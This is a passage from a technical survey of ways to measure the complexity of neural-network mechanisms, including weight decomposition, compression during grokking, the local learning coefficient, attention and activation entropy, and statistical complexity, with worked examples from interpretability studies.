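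Bushnaq and colleagues present the rank limit and the frequency penalty as proxies for simplicity, and say they have no reason to think these are the best ones. A low-rank subcomponent may still be complicated in other ways. They consider finding a principled, general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity to be an open problem.

A list of weights leaves out how the weights work together. For example, adding up a long list one number at a time takes more sequential steps than adding the numbers in pairs, but the weights for the two methods could take the same number of bits. The frequency penalty doesn't distinguish between these arrangements either. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what function connects them, so a graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output.

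Another problem is that the components vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.28 out of 1. This is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but low if the aim is to find the network's real parts. They are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally good decompositions. For a ranking, the variation matters more if one run divides a mechanism into three pieces and the next into ten than if the number of components stays about the same.

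Decomposing a whole network is also unnecessary for many purposes. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a version that recovers only the components a network uses on a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power. This suits measuring a single mechanism, though the chosen inputs then determine what the mechanism includes.

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied a different version to single weight matrices in larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone can't show which of these the model uses. Their method therefore learns activation features and weight components together. Each feature has one component, and the two switch on and off at the same time.

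To check whether components were meaningful, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the model succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time with those from VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing. The comparison may understate how well VPD works, because VPD has several settings that need careful tuning and Bushnaq and colleagues used it on a whole small network. In that network, its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as those of other methods. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using VPD to measure mechanisms in larger models.

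Cao and colleagues set every method to use 32 components per token on average. This makes the comparison of meanings fairer, but researchers can't use that average to show that one matrix does something more complicated than another. VPD does not fix the number in advance, but its count of 205 depends on the strength of the penalties. Counts from two networks are comparable only if researchers match the settings and the quality of the predictions.

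### Compressing a network while it learns

Researchers can also compress the weights without searching for components. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* to study *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Each network trained on 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible problems for one operation, such as addition, and had to answer the rest.

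Compressing the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, reveals almost nothing about a network's complexity. Trained weights are full of noise left over from their random starting values and from training, and noise doesn't compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed as much detail as possible without changing the network's loss (its prediction error) by more than a set tolerance. They replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, rounded the numbers, and then ran bzip2. They used a search program to look for the combination of rank and rounding that gave the smallest file.

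When networks were trained with *regularisation*, a pressure towards simpler weights, the file grew while they memorised the examples and shrank as they learned the rule. Networks trained without it memorised the examples but never learned the rule, and they generally stayed complex. The file grew and then shrank at several tolerances, although its size varied, since a looser tolerance allows a smaller file.

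The compression method mattered more. The full procedure compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than the naive approach. Rounding without reducing the rank gave files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and it did not show the rise and fall in some of the regularised networks. A weak compressor can therefore hide a real difference in complexity. The local learning coefficient, which researchers estimate from the loss around the trained weights, is related to how compressible a network is but does not depend on a compression program.

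The study is good evidence that description length can track a change in what a network has learned. It is also an easy case for a ranking, because it mostly compares a network with earlier versions of itself. The task, the number of weights and the compression method stay the same, much as Sampson's two states of English law belong to the same legal system. The file also contains the entire network, so a smaller file could mean either that one mechanism became simpler or that the network discarded a memorised table and kept a rule it already had.

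### Optimal codes for transformers

If every compression method can miss some regularity, it is natural to look for a code that misses none. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, studied whether one exists for transformers. In their two-part codes, the length of a model comes from a *prior*, a probability α that the code assigns to each possible model h before anyone sees the data:

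L(h) = −log₂ α(h)

A model with a prior probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits to describe. Anyone can make a particular network look simple by choosing a prior that gives it a high probability.

Shaw and colleagues call a code A universal if its shortest total description is never much longer than that of any other code B:

L_A(data) ≤ L_B(data) + c for every dataset

The constant c can depend on the two codes but not on the data. Such a code needs models that can carry out any computation, but a real transformer has a limited number of layers and a limited context. Shaw and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that some families of codes for transformers approach this ideal as the transformers grow.

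The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a general-purpose computer. Most of its weights act as an interpreter and stay the same for every program. The program itself is in extra tokens placed before the input. The code can then give each such transformer a length equal to the length of its program. Apart from a constant, a network that computes a simple function therefore has a short description, however many weights it contains.

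Imitating a computer step by step is an inefficient way to use a transformer, so Shaw and colleagues also designed a code suitable for ordinary training. In this code, weights take fewer bits if they are close to one of a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network whose weights they set by hand took about 870 bits to describe and was right every time, even on strings longer than those in training. A network trained from random weights, with description length as part of its objective, took 2.8 million bits. It learned the training examples perfectly but was right on only 60% of the longer strings, where guessing would give about 50%.

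The short solution existed and would have scored better under the code, but training did not find it. The description length of a trained network is therefore no guide to how simple its task is. A mechanism for an easy task can rank as complex because it is needlessly long.

The guarantee is also of little use for ranking small circuits. It concerns the best model for a set of data, while a ranking needs the length of a mechanism that already exists. And c is like the constant in Kolmogorov complexity: Shaw and colleagues note that it becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. Suppose that two codes never differ by more than c bits on any circuit. If one code makes circuit X longer than circuit Y by D bits, the other is certain to agree only if

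D > 2c

The circuits with 9 and 7 edges differ by 20 bits, so c would have to be less than 10 to guarantee their order. Almost no interpreter can be written in 10 bits, and even the handmade parity network took 870. Two codes that are both optimal in the sense of the theorem could therefore rank these circuits in opposite orders.

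## Measuring complexity from the loss around the trained weights

Some researchers measure complexity without choosing a code, by asking how far the trained weights can move before the network gets noticeably worse. The more nearby settings work almost as well, the less precisely the weights need to be described, and the simpler the network is in this sense.

The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. They take the trained weights w* and a small tolerance ε, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. The volume of this set, V(ε), is an area if the network has two weights, and has more dimensions if there are more weights.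 It shrinks with the tolerance:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). (The exact formula can include a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.) Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so locating the smaller set takes λ more bits.

### Two weights and a flat direction

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The loss is below ε inside a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The power of ε in this area is 1, so λ = 1.

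Now suppose the network multiplies its input by u and separately by v, then adds the two results, and the right answer is always 0. The loss is then proportional to (u + v)². *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) also uses this example. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the good weights form a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length within a fixed region doesn't depend on ε, so λ = ½. If u is 3 and v is −3, setting either weight to zero would ruin the output, yet the LLC is the same as for a network with only one weight.

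Lau and colleagues give a third example, u²v⁴, with an even lower LLC. The table shows how much of a square of area 4, centred on the origin, lies within a tolerance of 0.0001.

| Loss | Shape of the set of good weights | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | disc | 0.0003 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | strip | 0.04 | ½ |
| u²v⁴ | cross | 0.76 | ¼ |

At the origin, u²v⁴ has no curvature in any direction. A calculation based on curvature alone would therefore treat both weights as completely free, although the good weights fill less than a fifth of the square. Curvature is a common measure of how flat the loss is around a solution, but *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) rejects it as a substitute for volume because of this problem.

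The LLC has the opposite limitation. If the loss is 100u² + v², the area of good weights is only a tenth of the area of the disc, but λ is still 1. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of variables, such as rewriting a network in different units. This is useful because such changes are superficial, but it also means that two mechanisms can have the same LLC even if one needs much more precise weights at any given tolerance.

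Flat directions are common in larger networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) considers a network that uses one matrix to reduce 100 numbers to r numbers and a second matrix to expand them to 100 again. It has 200r weights. If the first matrix mixes the r intermediate numbers in a reversible way, the second can undo the mixing, which gives r² flat directions. The LLC is therefore

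λ = r(200 − r) / 2

With r = 100, the network has 20,000 weights but an LLC of 5,000, half of what it would be if the data determined every weight.

### The free-energy formula

The LLC also appears in a formula for the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example at the trained weights, and the logarithm is natural. F is the *free energy* of the region around those weights. It is low if the region contains many weights that predict the data well:

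F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) dw

The λ log n term follows from the volume formula. With n examples, a difference in loss much smaller than 1/n hardly affects the total, so the relevant tolerance is about 1/n. The volume at that tolerance is roughly c · n^−λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. The two terms resemble the two parts of a two-part code, with λ log n as the length of the model's description. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a two-part code in which this length is λ log n to leading order.

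Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 60. The second has the lower free energy once 0.05n exceeds 50 log n, at about 9,100 examples. With less data, the simpler solution has the lower free energy despite its higher loss. Singular learning theorists expect such switches, called phase transitions, as a learner sees more data. The theory is for Bayesian learning, which uses the data to assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Urdshals and colleagues note that for ordinary training, which changes the weights in small steps, the evidence is still only empirical.

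### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of the LLC are hard to compute. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper limit for three-layer networks. For models as large as a language model, researchers have to estimate the LLC.

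Lau and colleagues do this by disturbing the trained weights at random and recording how much the loss rises on average:

estimate of λ = nβ · (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

They draw the disturbed weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

so weights with a high loss are unlikely, and so are weights far from w*. The number β controls how strongly the draws avoid a high loss, and γ controls how strongly they stay near the trained weights.

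The two-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is u² + v² and γ is negligible, each weight raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average. Adding the two and multiplying by nβ gives 1. If the loss is (u + v)², only movement across the strip raises it, so the result is ½.

In a large network, a program samples the weights by taking many small steps from w*. Each step moves towards a lower loss on a small batch of data and back towards w*, with random noise added. Lau and colleagues tested this on networks without nonlinear functions, for which theorists have worked out the true LLC. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Nobody has comparable true values for transformers.

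The settings can affect a ranking. Ji and colleagues give a formula for the estimate when the loss is shaped like a simple bowl:

estimate of λ = ½ · Σ tμᵢ / (1 + tμᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and t is nβ/γ. Suppose mechanism A has one direction with a curvature of 100, and mechanism B has three directions, each with a curvature of 1. Their true LLCs are 0.5 and 1.5.

| Setting | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
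|---|---|---|
| t = 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| t = 100 | 0.50 | 1.49 |

At the lower setting, the estimate depends mostly on total curvature, so A ranks above B. At the higher setting, the estimate is close to the number of directions that matter, so B ranks above A.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the pull towards w* by estimating the volume itself, using only a few samples. The result then depends on the tolerance, a dependence the LLC was meant to remove.

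### A ranking of attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, produced the most direct ranking of a network's parts so far. They refined the LLC in two ways. The *weight-refined* version varies only the weights of one part of the network, such as an attention head, and keeps all the others at their trained values. The *data-refined* version measures the loss on a chosen set of data, such as computer code, which need not be the training data. Both can be applied at once:

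λ(part, data) = lim log₂ [vol(ε) / vol(ε/2)] as ε → 0

where vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of that part's weights whose loss on that data is within ε of the trained loss.

Their network was a transformer with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, without any layers of neurons. To find out what each head did, they ablated it and examined the 1,000 tokens whose predictions suffered most. The second layer contained three kinds of heads:

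- Two *induction heads* continued repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier in a text, such a head helps predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".
- Two heads matched brackets or similar pairs, such as quotation marks and "neither … nor".
- Four heads had mostly memorised *n-grams*, common sequences such as "Associated Press", or *skip n-grams*, which have a gap, as in "prevent … from".

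Wang and colleagues use the term "multigram heads" for both the bracket-matching heads and the n-gram heads, although the two kinds are far apart in their ranking. At the end of training, the four n-gram heads had the highest weight-refined LLCs in the second layer, while the bracket-matching and induction heads had the lowest.

A likely explanation is that every memorised phrase further constrains a head's weights, while an induction head can apply one rule to any repeated sequence. In each layer, the number of different patterns found for a head accounted for about 80% of the variation in LLC between heads. That figure is rough because each layer has only eight heads, but it fits the explanation.

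The ranking therefore reflects how much information a mechanism stores more than how intricate its procedure is. The heads that match nested brackets rank below a head that has learned phrases such as "year-ago", even though matching brackets requires keeping track of which one opened last. Description length ranks a record of coin flips above the digits of pi for a similar reason.

The ranking may also partly reflect how much the network relies on each head. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different text, and ranking the heads by the resulting rise in loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by LLC. This agreement supports using the LLC to find important heads, but a head can be important without being complicated. To separate importance from complexity, researchers would need to compare equally important heads that perform tasks of different complexity.

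Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they have some confidence in the order of the heads. Their settings correspond to t = 0.15, the lower value in the example of mechanisms A and B. Whether a higher value would change the order of the heads depends on the curvatures of the real heads. Their ranking was similar to one based on total curvature.

### How the ranking changed during training

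Early in training, the heads had similar LLCs. The network first learned pairs of adjacent tokens and then longer n-grams. After that, the LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall. The induction heads formed later, one several thousand steps before the other. A ranking from an early checkpoint would therefore be a poor guide to the final one.

Heads with the same job had LLC curves of similar shape. When Wang and colleagues grouped the second-layer heads by their curves, the two induction heads formed one group, and a finer division also put the two bracket-matching heads together. They repeated the training three times from different random initial weights. The curves were similar and the groups were mostly the same, although some of the networks developed only one induction head.

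The ranking also depended on the data. On general text, the n-gram heads ranked above the induction heads. On code, disturbing the multigram heads in the second layer raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads. Code repeats variable names and syntax but contains few of the phrases the n-gram heads memorised. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Ablation confirmed that this head was more involved in repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters. Researchers can also use a single passage as the data, which helps to detect memorised text.

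### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues used the data-refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described. They trained a second transformer with only one layer and measured how well the two-layer network's heads reproduced the one-layer network's predictions. A one-layer transformer can learn only fairly simple patterns, so the LLC on this task indicates how much a head's weights are involved in such patterns.

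These LLCs began to fall relative to those on ordinary text at about the time the network started developing heads that attend to the previous token. The fall was largest in a group that included the induction heads, which was unsurprising because they had developed other functions. But the group also included the first-layer multigram heads, even though ablation suggested that they helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had lost some simple patterns as they came to support the second layer.

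Several other tests supported this. One first-layer head initially helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, ablating it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, as did ablating one of the bracket-matching heads in the second layer. The team then ablated the first-layer multigram heads but let only that second-layer head receive the altered signals. This made the network worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the time expected from the LLCs. For brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. The weights were also consistent with this, as the attention patterns of the second-layer multigram heads came to depend more on the first-layer ones.

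The team named this pattern of cooperation the *multigram circuit*. They used the LLC as a clue to where to look, but most of the evidence for how the heads worked together came from ablation and the weights. The LLC of a single head can't measure the whole circuit because it keeps the other heads fixed. The definition also allows all of a circuit's heads to vary at once, but the result needn't equal the sum of their separate LLCs. For example, in the loss (u + v)², each weight has an LLC of ½ when the other is fixed, and the two varied together also have an LLC of ½, rather than 1.

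### Comparing the coefficient with compression

If the LLC measures how precisely a network's weights need to be specified, networks with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. By their argument, the precision needed to keep the rise in loss below ε is roughly

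bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. They compressed each checkpoint until its loss had risen by 0.5 and compared the amount of compression with the estimated LLC.

| Compression method | Relation to the LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | Higher LLC, more precision needed; close to a straight line over selected checkpoints |
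| Rounding weights, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but a poorer straight-line fit |
| Replacing matrices with lower-rank ones | Mostly less compressible as the LLC rises, but level late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less tolerance for noise as the LLC rises |
| Adding equally strong noise to every weight | No simple pattern |
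| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare with the LLC |

For the first method, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation within the selected ranges of checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues call this an independent check on their LLC estimates. The check is weaker than the 98% makes it look, because they left some checkpoints out of the fits and each line compares a model only with earlier and later versions of itself. The LLC and the precision the weights needed both generally rose during training, and plotting precision against the number of training steps gave similar curves. Any other quantity that rose steadily during training might have fitted nearly as well.

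The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. If a model with a billion weights had an LLC of 500, halving the tolerance would take only half a millionth of a bit more per weight. Urdshals and colleagues list these values among the serious problems with current estimates. Another is that the results depend on β, although in theory they shouldn't. The team therefore used the same settings throughout each model's training, hoping that any distortion would stay the same. Ranking different heads requires the stronger assumption that the distortion is similar for heads with very different functions.

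### Whether the coefficient shows circuits forming

Hoogland and van Wingerden call the LLC "arguably the correct measure of model complexity", mainly because it follows from a theory of learning, accounts for flat directions and doesn't change when someone rewrites the network in other variables. These are good reasons to prefer it to a count of weights or to curvature, but they don't establish that it captures everything people mean by complexity, such as the number of steps in a computation. Hoogland and van Wingerden are much more cautious about estimates of the LLC, which can come out negative or infinite, and warn users to check how the results depend on the settings.

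In 2026 one researcher tested whether changes in the LLC reveal when a circuit forms, using a tiny network that had to compress several features into two dimensions. In the textbook account, the network's weights stay on a plateau and then suddenly make fuller use of the second dimension. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with the same settings showed this jump. When the jump was clean, the LLC was higher at that point than at random points in the same run. But the features had appeared much earlier, at around step 700, and the LLC did not show when they appeared.

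The researcher also trained the network on data for which it would keep only two features, so no jump was expected. The LLC drifted about three times as much as it had with the standard data. A change in the LLC is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has formed.

This was a very small test. The missing jumps mostly show that training is unpredictable, and they would be a problem for any measure checked on only one run. The drift is more damaging, because one clear counterexample refutes a general rule, even in a toy network. But the comparison changed the data as well as removing the jump, and the LLC depends on the data. The test also provides no direct evidence about ranking the heads of a finished network, where the data and the checkpoint stay the same.

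Ji and colleagues provide evidence from a much larger model, Pythia-1B. They first used ablation and similar experiments to identify a circuit that matches brackets, to compare with the loss around the weights. They then examined all 144 of the model's attention heads and neuron layers at 154 checkpoints. When the total curvature for a part changed, that part's effect on the model's answers tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, which fits the drift in the toy network. An estimate at a high value of t was more specific to individual parts, but it did not follow the growth of a part of the circuit that had already formed.

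They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the LLC. With standard settings, the sampling program moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the draws were no longer usefully near the trained model. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. Ji and colleagues instead restricted their draws to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and calculated how much of each estimate came from curvature alone.

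## Measuring entropy

Entropy is much easier to calculate than the local learning coefficient because it requires only a list of probabilities, but choosing that list is difficult. Linguists who measured the entropy of word forms used the frequency of each form in a text. For an attention head, researchers could use how often each value occurs among its weights, how often each activation occurs over a set of texts, or how the head divides its attention among the tokens. These choices can give very different scores. If a head always attends to the previous token, its attention has zero entropy, but its output changes with almost every token.

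### Attention entropy

At each token, a head's attention weights add up to 1, so they can be used as probabilities in the entropy formula to calculate the head's attention entropy. A head that always attends to just the previous token gives it a weight of 1, so the entropy is 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 8 tokens gives each a weight of 1/8, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The second head ranks higher by entropy, although it has less to compute. If the parameters that produce its scores are all zero, every token gets the same score and attention is spread evenly. The first head needs parameters that distinguish one position from another to find the previous token.

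The entropy of a head that spreads its attention evenly also rises over the course of a text, from 3 bits at the 8th token to 10 bits at the 1,024th. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens the head can attend to, which gives 1 in both cases.

The first token of a text causes a different problem. It usually carries little information, but in Llama and other widely used models it often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over eight others. Its entropy is 0.77 bits, but leaving out the first token and rescaling the other shares raises it to 3 bits. A head that divides its attention equally between two later tokens has 1 bit either way, so which head ranks higher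 depends on whether the first token is included. For LLaMA-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.

Low attention entropy can also mean that a head is idle. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ablated single heads in three models. Ablating heads that attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text barely changed the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Such a head can have almost the same entropy as one that reliably attends to the previous token.

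### Activation and weight entropy

Activations can take any value within a range, so researchers have to divide the range into intervals before they can count frequencies. Halving the width of narrow intervals adds about 1 bit to the entropy. Even if researchers record only whether a neuron is active, the entropy mostly reflects how common its input is. A neuron that is active at one token in a thousand, perhaps because it responds to a rare legal phrase, has an entropy of 0.011 bits. One that is active half the time, perhaps because it responds to a space at the start of a word, has an entropy of 1 bit.

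Researchers have used "entropy" for several quantities measured on whole layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the activations in Llama 3.2-1B by converting them to zeros and ones. This entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens until it levelled off, and was higher in deeper layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions. In Llama 3.1-8B, matrix entropy was high in the first layer, dropped sharply, and then rose to a peak around layer 27. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) turns the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and calculates the entropy of that prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

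The entropy of a mechanism's weights does not depend on how they are arranged. A four-by-four grid of eight zeros and eight ones has 1 bit of entropy per weight, whether it is a checkerboard or a random jumble. Shuffling all the weights in a trained matrix would almost certainly destroy its mechanisms without changing the entropy. Entropy is highest when every value is equally common, so weights drawn uniformly at random have the highest entropy even though they do nothing useful. Measuring the entropy of blocks of weights instead of individual weights captures some of the arrangement, but random weights still score highest.

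### Entropy against algorithmic complexity

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, compared entropy with an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. They used networks whose weights can take only two values and cut each weight matrix into four-by-four blocks. For the entropy, they counted how often each pattern occurred. For the other measure, they used a table from earlier simulations of huge numbers of very small programs. If many of these programs print a certain pattern, the pattern probably has a short description. The estimate for a matrix is

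Σ (Kⱼ + log₂ nⱼ)

where the sum runs over the different patterns, Kⱼ is the complexity of pattern j according to the table, and nⱼ is the number of times it occurs. Fifty copies of one pattern therefore cost only 5.6 bits more than a single copy.

The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in images reduced to ten by ten pixels. Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 networks of each of five sizes, each on a different sample of 25,000 images, and calculated how closely the two measures followed the training loss. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for three of the sizes and for a control experiment with random inputs and labels.

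| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Data | Algorithmic estimate and loss | Entropy and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | digits | 0.72–0.81 | 0.45–0.53 |
| 32 and 16 | digits | 0.90–0.92 | 0.69–0.74 |
| 128 and 64 | digits | 0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| 32 and 16 | random | 0.72–0.77 | 0.76–0.80 |

The algorithmic estimate followed the loss more closely at every size, but the comparison put entropy at a disadvantage in the small networks. The first weight matrix of the smallest network has 800 weights, which make only 50 blocks. Each block can have any of 65,536 patterns, so 50 random blocks will almost always all be different. Their entropy is then log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, and it can't fall until some blocks repeat, whereas the algorithmic estimate can fall as soon as the patterns become more regular. Entropy calculated from smaller blocks might have followed the loss more closely.

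High correlations are also easy to get here, because the loss and both measures tend to fall during training. Even on random data, which a network can only memorise, the algorithmic estimate's correlation with the loss was above 0.7. Sakabe and colleagues point out that the estimate no longer did better than entropy on this data, and take this as a sign that it detects real structure. The estimate becomes more like entropy as networks grow, because repeat counts make up more of the score.

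In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (April 2026), Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues extended the method to ordinary networks, whose weights have many possible values. They round each weight to one of, say, 256 levels and write the level as eight binary digits. The first digits of all the weights form one grid of zeros and ones, the second digits form another, and so on. They estimate the complexity of each grid from the same kind of table and add up the results.

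To check that the method responds to arrangement, they shuffled an ordered object of up to a million symbols. The symbol frequencies, and so the entropy of single symbols, stayed the same, but the new method's estimate rose. Methods that kept only one digit per weight, or put all the digits into a single string, showed a smaller or less stable difference between the ordered and shuffled versions.

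Bakhtiarifard and colleagues then scored 100 trained image models with up to 100 million weights. In every model, the grid of first digits was simpler than it would be with random weights, while the grids of the last digits looked random. This fits DeMoss and colleagues' earlier finding that trained weights contain a lot of noise. In a network that learned modular arithmetic, the score stayed high until the network could solve new problems, as file size had in the DeMoss study of grokking.

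In another experiment, networks trained on more pictures of clothing were more accurate and had lower scores, and the score of the largest network fell to about 5% of its starting value. But a different network, with an accuracy of 86%, still scored about 96% as high as random weights. How far the score falls evidently depends heavily on the network and how it was trained. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also scored the layers of an image model separately and found large differences with no clear trend, but they did not score individual mechanisms.

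The method has limitations as a basis for such a ranking. It treats the grids as independent, so it overestimates the complexity of weights whose digits are related. Large grids also exhaust the table of patterns. By the team's formula, a random grid of about 3 million digits contains 95% of the possible four-by-four patterns, and a single matrix in a large language model can be several times that size. The score can also depend on the order of the neurons in a layer, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, alters the blocks but not the network's output. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues criticise measures of flatness because these can change when the network's function does not, and the same objection applies here.

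### Measures that give noise a low score

Kolmogorov complexity is also highest for noise, so estimating it better would not solve that problem. Physicists have developed two measures for processes that produce sequences, and both are zero for coin flips and for a single symbol repeated forever.

Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, explain the first, *excess entropy*. Let h(L) be the entropy of a symbol when the L − 1 symbols before it are known. As L grows, h(L) falls towards the entropy rate h, the uncertainty that no amount of context removes. The excess entropy is the sum of the differences:

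E = Σ (h(L) − h), for L = 1, 2, 3, …

E equals the information that the whole past carries about the whole future. For a fair coin, h(L) is always 1 bit, so every difference is 0 and so is E. For "ababab…", h(1) is 1 bit and all later values are 0, so E is 1 bit, which is the information the past gives about whether the next symbol is a or b.

The second measure, *statistical complexity*, is the memory needed for the best possible prediction. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) defines a causal state as the group of all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future, and the statistical complexity, C, as the entropy of the causal states' probabilities. All pasts of a fair coin lead to the same prediction, so there is one state and C is 0. The sequence "ababab…" has two states, one before each a and one before each b. Each has a probability of ½, so C is 1 bit.

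| Sequence | Entropy rate | Excess entropy | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "aaaa…" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "abab…" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, coin flip, repeated | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Coin flips, but a 1 after every 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Two coin flips, then 1 if they differ and 0 if not, repeated | 0.67 | 2 | 2.25 |

The fourth sequence is the one from Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai that mixes order and chance. Predicting it only requires remembering which of three positions comes next, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits however long the sequence is. The last two sequences have the same entropy rate, but predicting them takes very different amounts of memory.

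The fifth sequence shows how statistical complexity and excess entropy can differ. A predictor has to remember whether the last symbol was a 0, which takes 0.92 bits, but knowing this removes only 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the future. *Computational Mechanics* proves that statistical complexity is never lower than excess entropy. Statistical complexity seems more relevant to mechanisms, because it measures how much a mechanism has to store.

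Neither measure captures everything. Crutchfield and Feldman note that all sequences that repeat every five symbols have the same excess entropy, log₂ 5, although some take longer to recognise than others. Estimating the two measures from short blocks of the binary digits of pi would give about 0 for both, despite the depth of the calculation that produces the digits.

### Applying them to transformers

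As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the full excess entropy or statistical complexity of any head or circuit in a trained transformer. Most related work is about the data. For example, *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows that the excess entropy of the training text equals the total extra loss an ideal model incurs while it has too little context.

Applying these measures to a head's output could overstate the head's complexity. A head that copied the previous token at every step would reproduce the text one token late, so its output would have the same excess entropy as the text, and the head would seem as complex as the language. One remedy is to measure how much memory is needed to predict the output when the input is known. The copying head would then need to store only one token. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) uses a version of causal states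 designed for systems that turn inputs into outputs.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also uses causal states to predict what a network should represent. However, finding the states in the activations is weak evidence that the network learned them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with four hidden states and tried to recover the rules for moving between the states from the networks' activations. When the symbols made the states easy to identify, untrained networks' activations worked about as well for this as those of trained networks.

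Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, calculated something closer to excess entropy for pairs of attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They recorded the strength of each head's output while the models wrote 100-token answers, and measured how much the two heads' values at one token revealed about their values at the next:

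I(X¹ₜ, X²ₜ ; X¹ₜ₊₁, X²ₜ₊₁)

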